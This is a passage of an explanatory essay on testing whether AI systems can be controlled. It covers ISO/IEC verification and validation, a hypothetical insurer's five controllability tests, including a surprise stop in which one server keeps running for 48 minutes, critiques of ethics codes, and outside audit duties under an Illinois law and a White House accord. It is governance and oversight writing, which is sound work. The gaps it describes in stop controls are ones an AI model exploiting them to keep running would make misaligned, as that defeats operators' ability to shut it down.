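The technical specification on controllable AI divides testing into verification and validation. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended purpose. A stop control that shuts down benefits software within the required minute passes verification. If caseworkers are then left without files and claimants go without rent money as a result, the control fails validation, because its purpose was to prevent harm.

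The ISO/IEC specification provides for two kinds of verification test. Functional tests check whether a control does what it should, for example whether a stop command stops the software. Non-functional tests check how well it does so, such as how quickly it works on an overloaded server. Validation can also be retrospective, using the records of a system already in use, so an organisation that has had to stop its software in a real incident can use that incident as evidence. The specification includes model documents for recording both verification and validation, which make it harder to overlook an unfavourable result.

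According to the specification, control is effective only if the operator can use it for a specific purpose with acceptable side effects, uses the correct set of control points, and gets the intended result. The designers should therefore define states such as "paused" and "stopped" so that qualified people can observe them, and make each state last long enough to test. A deep learning system may have states that nobody has identified, because designers cannot determine every possible output in advance. A stop that works during normal operation may fail in one of these states, which is a reason to test it during faults and heavy loads as well.

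The specification covers intervention in AI systems, so it is most useful for testing whether a system can be changed or stopped. It is less useful for finding a person's data or listing who can read a file, because those questions concern the whole organisation.

### An insurer takes the tests

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's software, which decides 200 claims an hour, runs on 40 servers. The insurer hires a tester and agrees on the pass marks in advance.

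| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one person's data | All 14 known locations within 5 working days | All 14 in 3 days | Pass |
| List a file's readers | A complete list within a day | 212 accounts in 5 hours, but 2 missing | Fail |
| Make a change and undo it | Change within 10 working days, with at most 25 errors in 1,000 claims; old version back within 2 hours | 6 days, 23 errors; 50 minutes | Pass |
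| Stop without warning | No further decisions after 60 minutes | 79 minutes | Fail |
| Work a day on the fallback | Every urgent claim decided that day; backlog cleared within a week | All 300 decided; about 4½ days | Pass |

A tester bought travel insurance under an invented name, claimed for a lost suitcase and complained by telephone. She used her own records and the insurer's contracts with suppliers to identify 14 places that should hold her data. The staff found her data in all 14, including a recording at an outside call centre. They took three days, well within the month that European law normally gives an organisation to answer a person's request for their data. The insurer should still repeat the search for other customers, especially ones who joined before it installed its present systems.

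For the access test she chose a medical report from an injury claim. The log showed that 31 accounts had opened it in the past year. Two of them, used by a backup program and an engineer at the software supplier, were not on the list. The insurer failed over these two accounts out of 214 because nobody was reviewing them, and there may be more, since the log recorded only accounts that had been used.

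The staff removed postcodes from the model and retrained it. They predicted that this would change at most 3 per cent of the previous week's 33,600 decisions, and it changed 2.1 per cent. Errors in 1,000 claims checked by hand rose from 20 to 23, which was within the limit. When the staff restored the old version, it reproduced all 33,600 original decisions.

The tester telephoned the engineer on duty at 2:40 on a Sunday morning and told him to treat the software as faulty. He answered after 4 minutes, spent 21 minutes trying to reach a manager for permission, and then stopped the software in 6. One server did not receive the command and ran for another 48 minutes. He was slow to notice because a single server decides only about five claims an hour. If that server had stopped with the rest, the insurer would have passed comfortably, even with the wasted phone calls. In the specification's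 terms, the engineer did not have the correct set of control points. The total of 79 minutes does not include the time needed to notice a fault, because the tester reported it herself. She could measure that next time by secretly submitting claims that the software is known to get wrong.

On the fallback day, 20 caseworkers decided 420 claims, 21 each, including all 300 urgent ones. The software's decisions on the other 4,380 went out at midnight. In a real stop, those claims would have become a backlog. The software can handle 240 claims an hour, so it would have cleared them in about four and a half days on top of its normal work. The caseworkers read the files on the claims system, so the pass applies only to a deliberate stop that leaves the files available. The insurer should repeat the exercise with the whole system unavailable.

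The insurer does not yet have control of its data and software. It passed three of the five tests, but counting passes would repeat the mistake in the questionnaire's threshold, because a fast search for customers' data doesn't make up for a server that keeps running. The repairs are fairly cheap. The insurer can give the engineer written authority to stop the software, make every server renew its permission to run, and include programs and suppliers' staff in its access lists. The tester should then repeat the test with a different file at a different hour, because the staff will have corrected the list for the medical report.

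### Principles without a profession

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist of technology, doubts that codes such as Merck KGaA's achieve much. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he noted that many of them borrow their principles from medical ethics, and argued that AI developers have none of the institutional supports that make principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can take away their licence.

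This criticism applies directly to the Code of Digital Ethics, which took four of its five core principles from biomedical ethics. The company could copy the wording, but it couldn't rely on the medical profession's courts and licensing boards. Nemat and colleagues accept part of the criticism, citing Mittelstadt on guidelines too "lofty" to put into practice, and offer their questionnaire as a remedy. The five tests go further than the questionnaire in making principles practical. They suit controllability better than most principles, because timing how long a system takes to stop is easier than measuring justice. But a test doesn't create a duty for a company's engineers towards the people affected, or a penalty for anybody when the company fails.

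A related charge is that companies judge themselves. According to Merck KGaA's website, its Executive Board appoints the advisory panel. The company's employees write the problem statement and answer the questions, and its managers decide whether to follow the advice. The panel's members come from outside the company, which is an advantage. Nemat and colleagues argue that written records make it easier to follow up on recommendations. They say this eases worries about "ethics washing", the use of ethics for show, but such records can reassure outsiders only if outsiders can read them.

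The insurer would be open to the same criticism if its own managers ran the tests. They could pick an easy file, warn the engineer on duty, or quietly drop the fallback day after a bad result.

### What outside auditors add

An outside auditor can choose what to test and has less reason than the organisation to hope for a pass. Daniel Garrie, the court's expert in the Facebook lawsuit, in effect gave the company the search test when he asked where it kept personal data. Facebook's own procedures had evidently not forced it to find out. Publication also matters, because an auditor who reports only to the client may change very little. Deloitte warned the Post Office in 2014 that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch data, but the Post Office went on denying it in public.

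The newest audit duty for AI developers is in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for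 a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, contains useful rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

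The engrossed text requires none of the five tests. It comes closest to the access test by requiring developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfer. An auditor could hardly assess that protection without asking who can reach the weights. Developers must also describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which could include a timed stop. The text doesn't mention finding one person's data, undoing a change or operating with a fallback. These omissions are understandable because the law is about catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

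The developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. If a developer promises a surprise stop every three months, the auditor has to check whether the stops took place. If it promises only to maintain "appropriate" shutdown procedures, the auditor may have little more to do than confirm that a document exists. The law therefore reduces self-policing without ending it, because the developer still decides most of what the auditor checks.

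The federal arrangement is looser. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the document of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments. Axios summed up its terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments Stan lists don't name any of the five tests, so each company could choose whether to include a stop drill in its January standards.

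The insurer falls outside both arrangements because it does not train frontier models. If it operates in the EU, DORA already requires it to test its IT continuity plans at least once a year, which covers part of the fallback test. For the rest, it can voluntarily hire an auditor, write the five tests into the contract, let the auditor choose the file and the time, and commit in advance to publishing the results.
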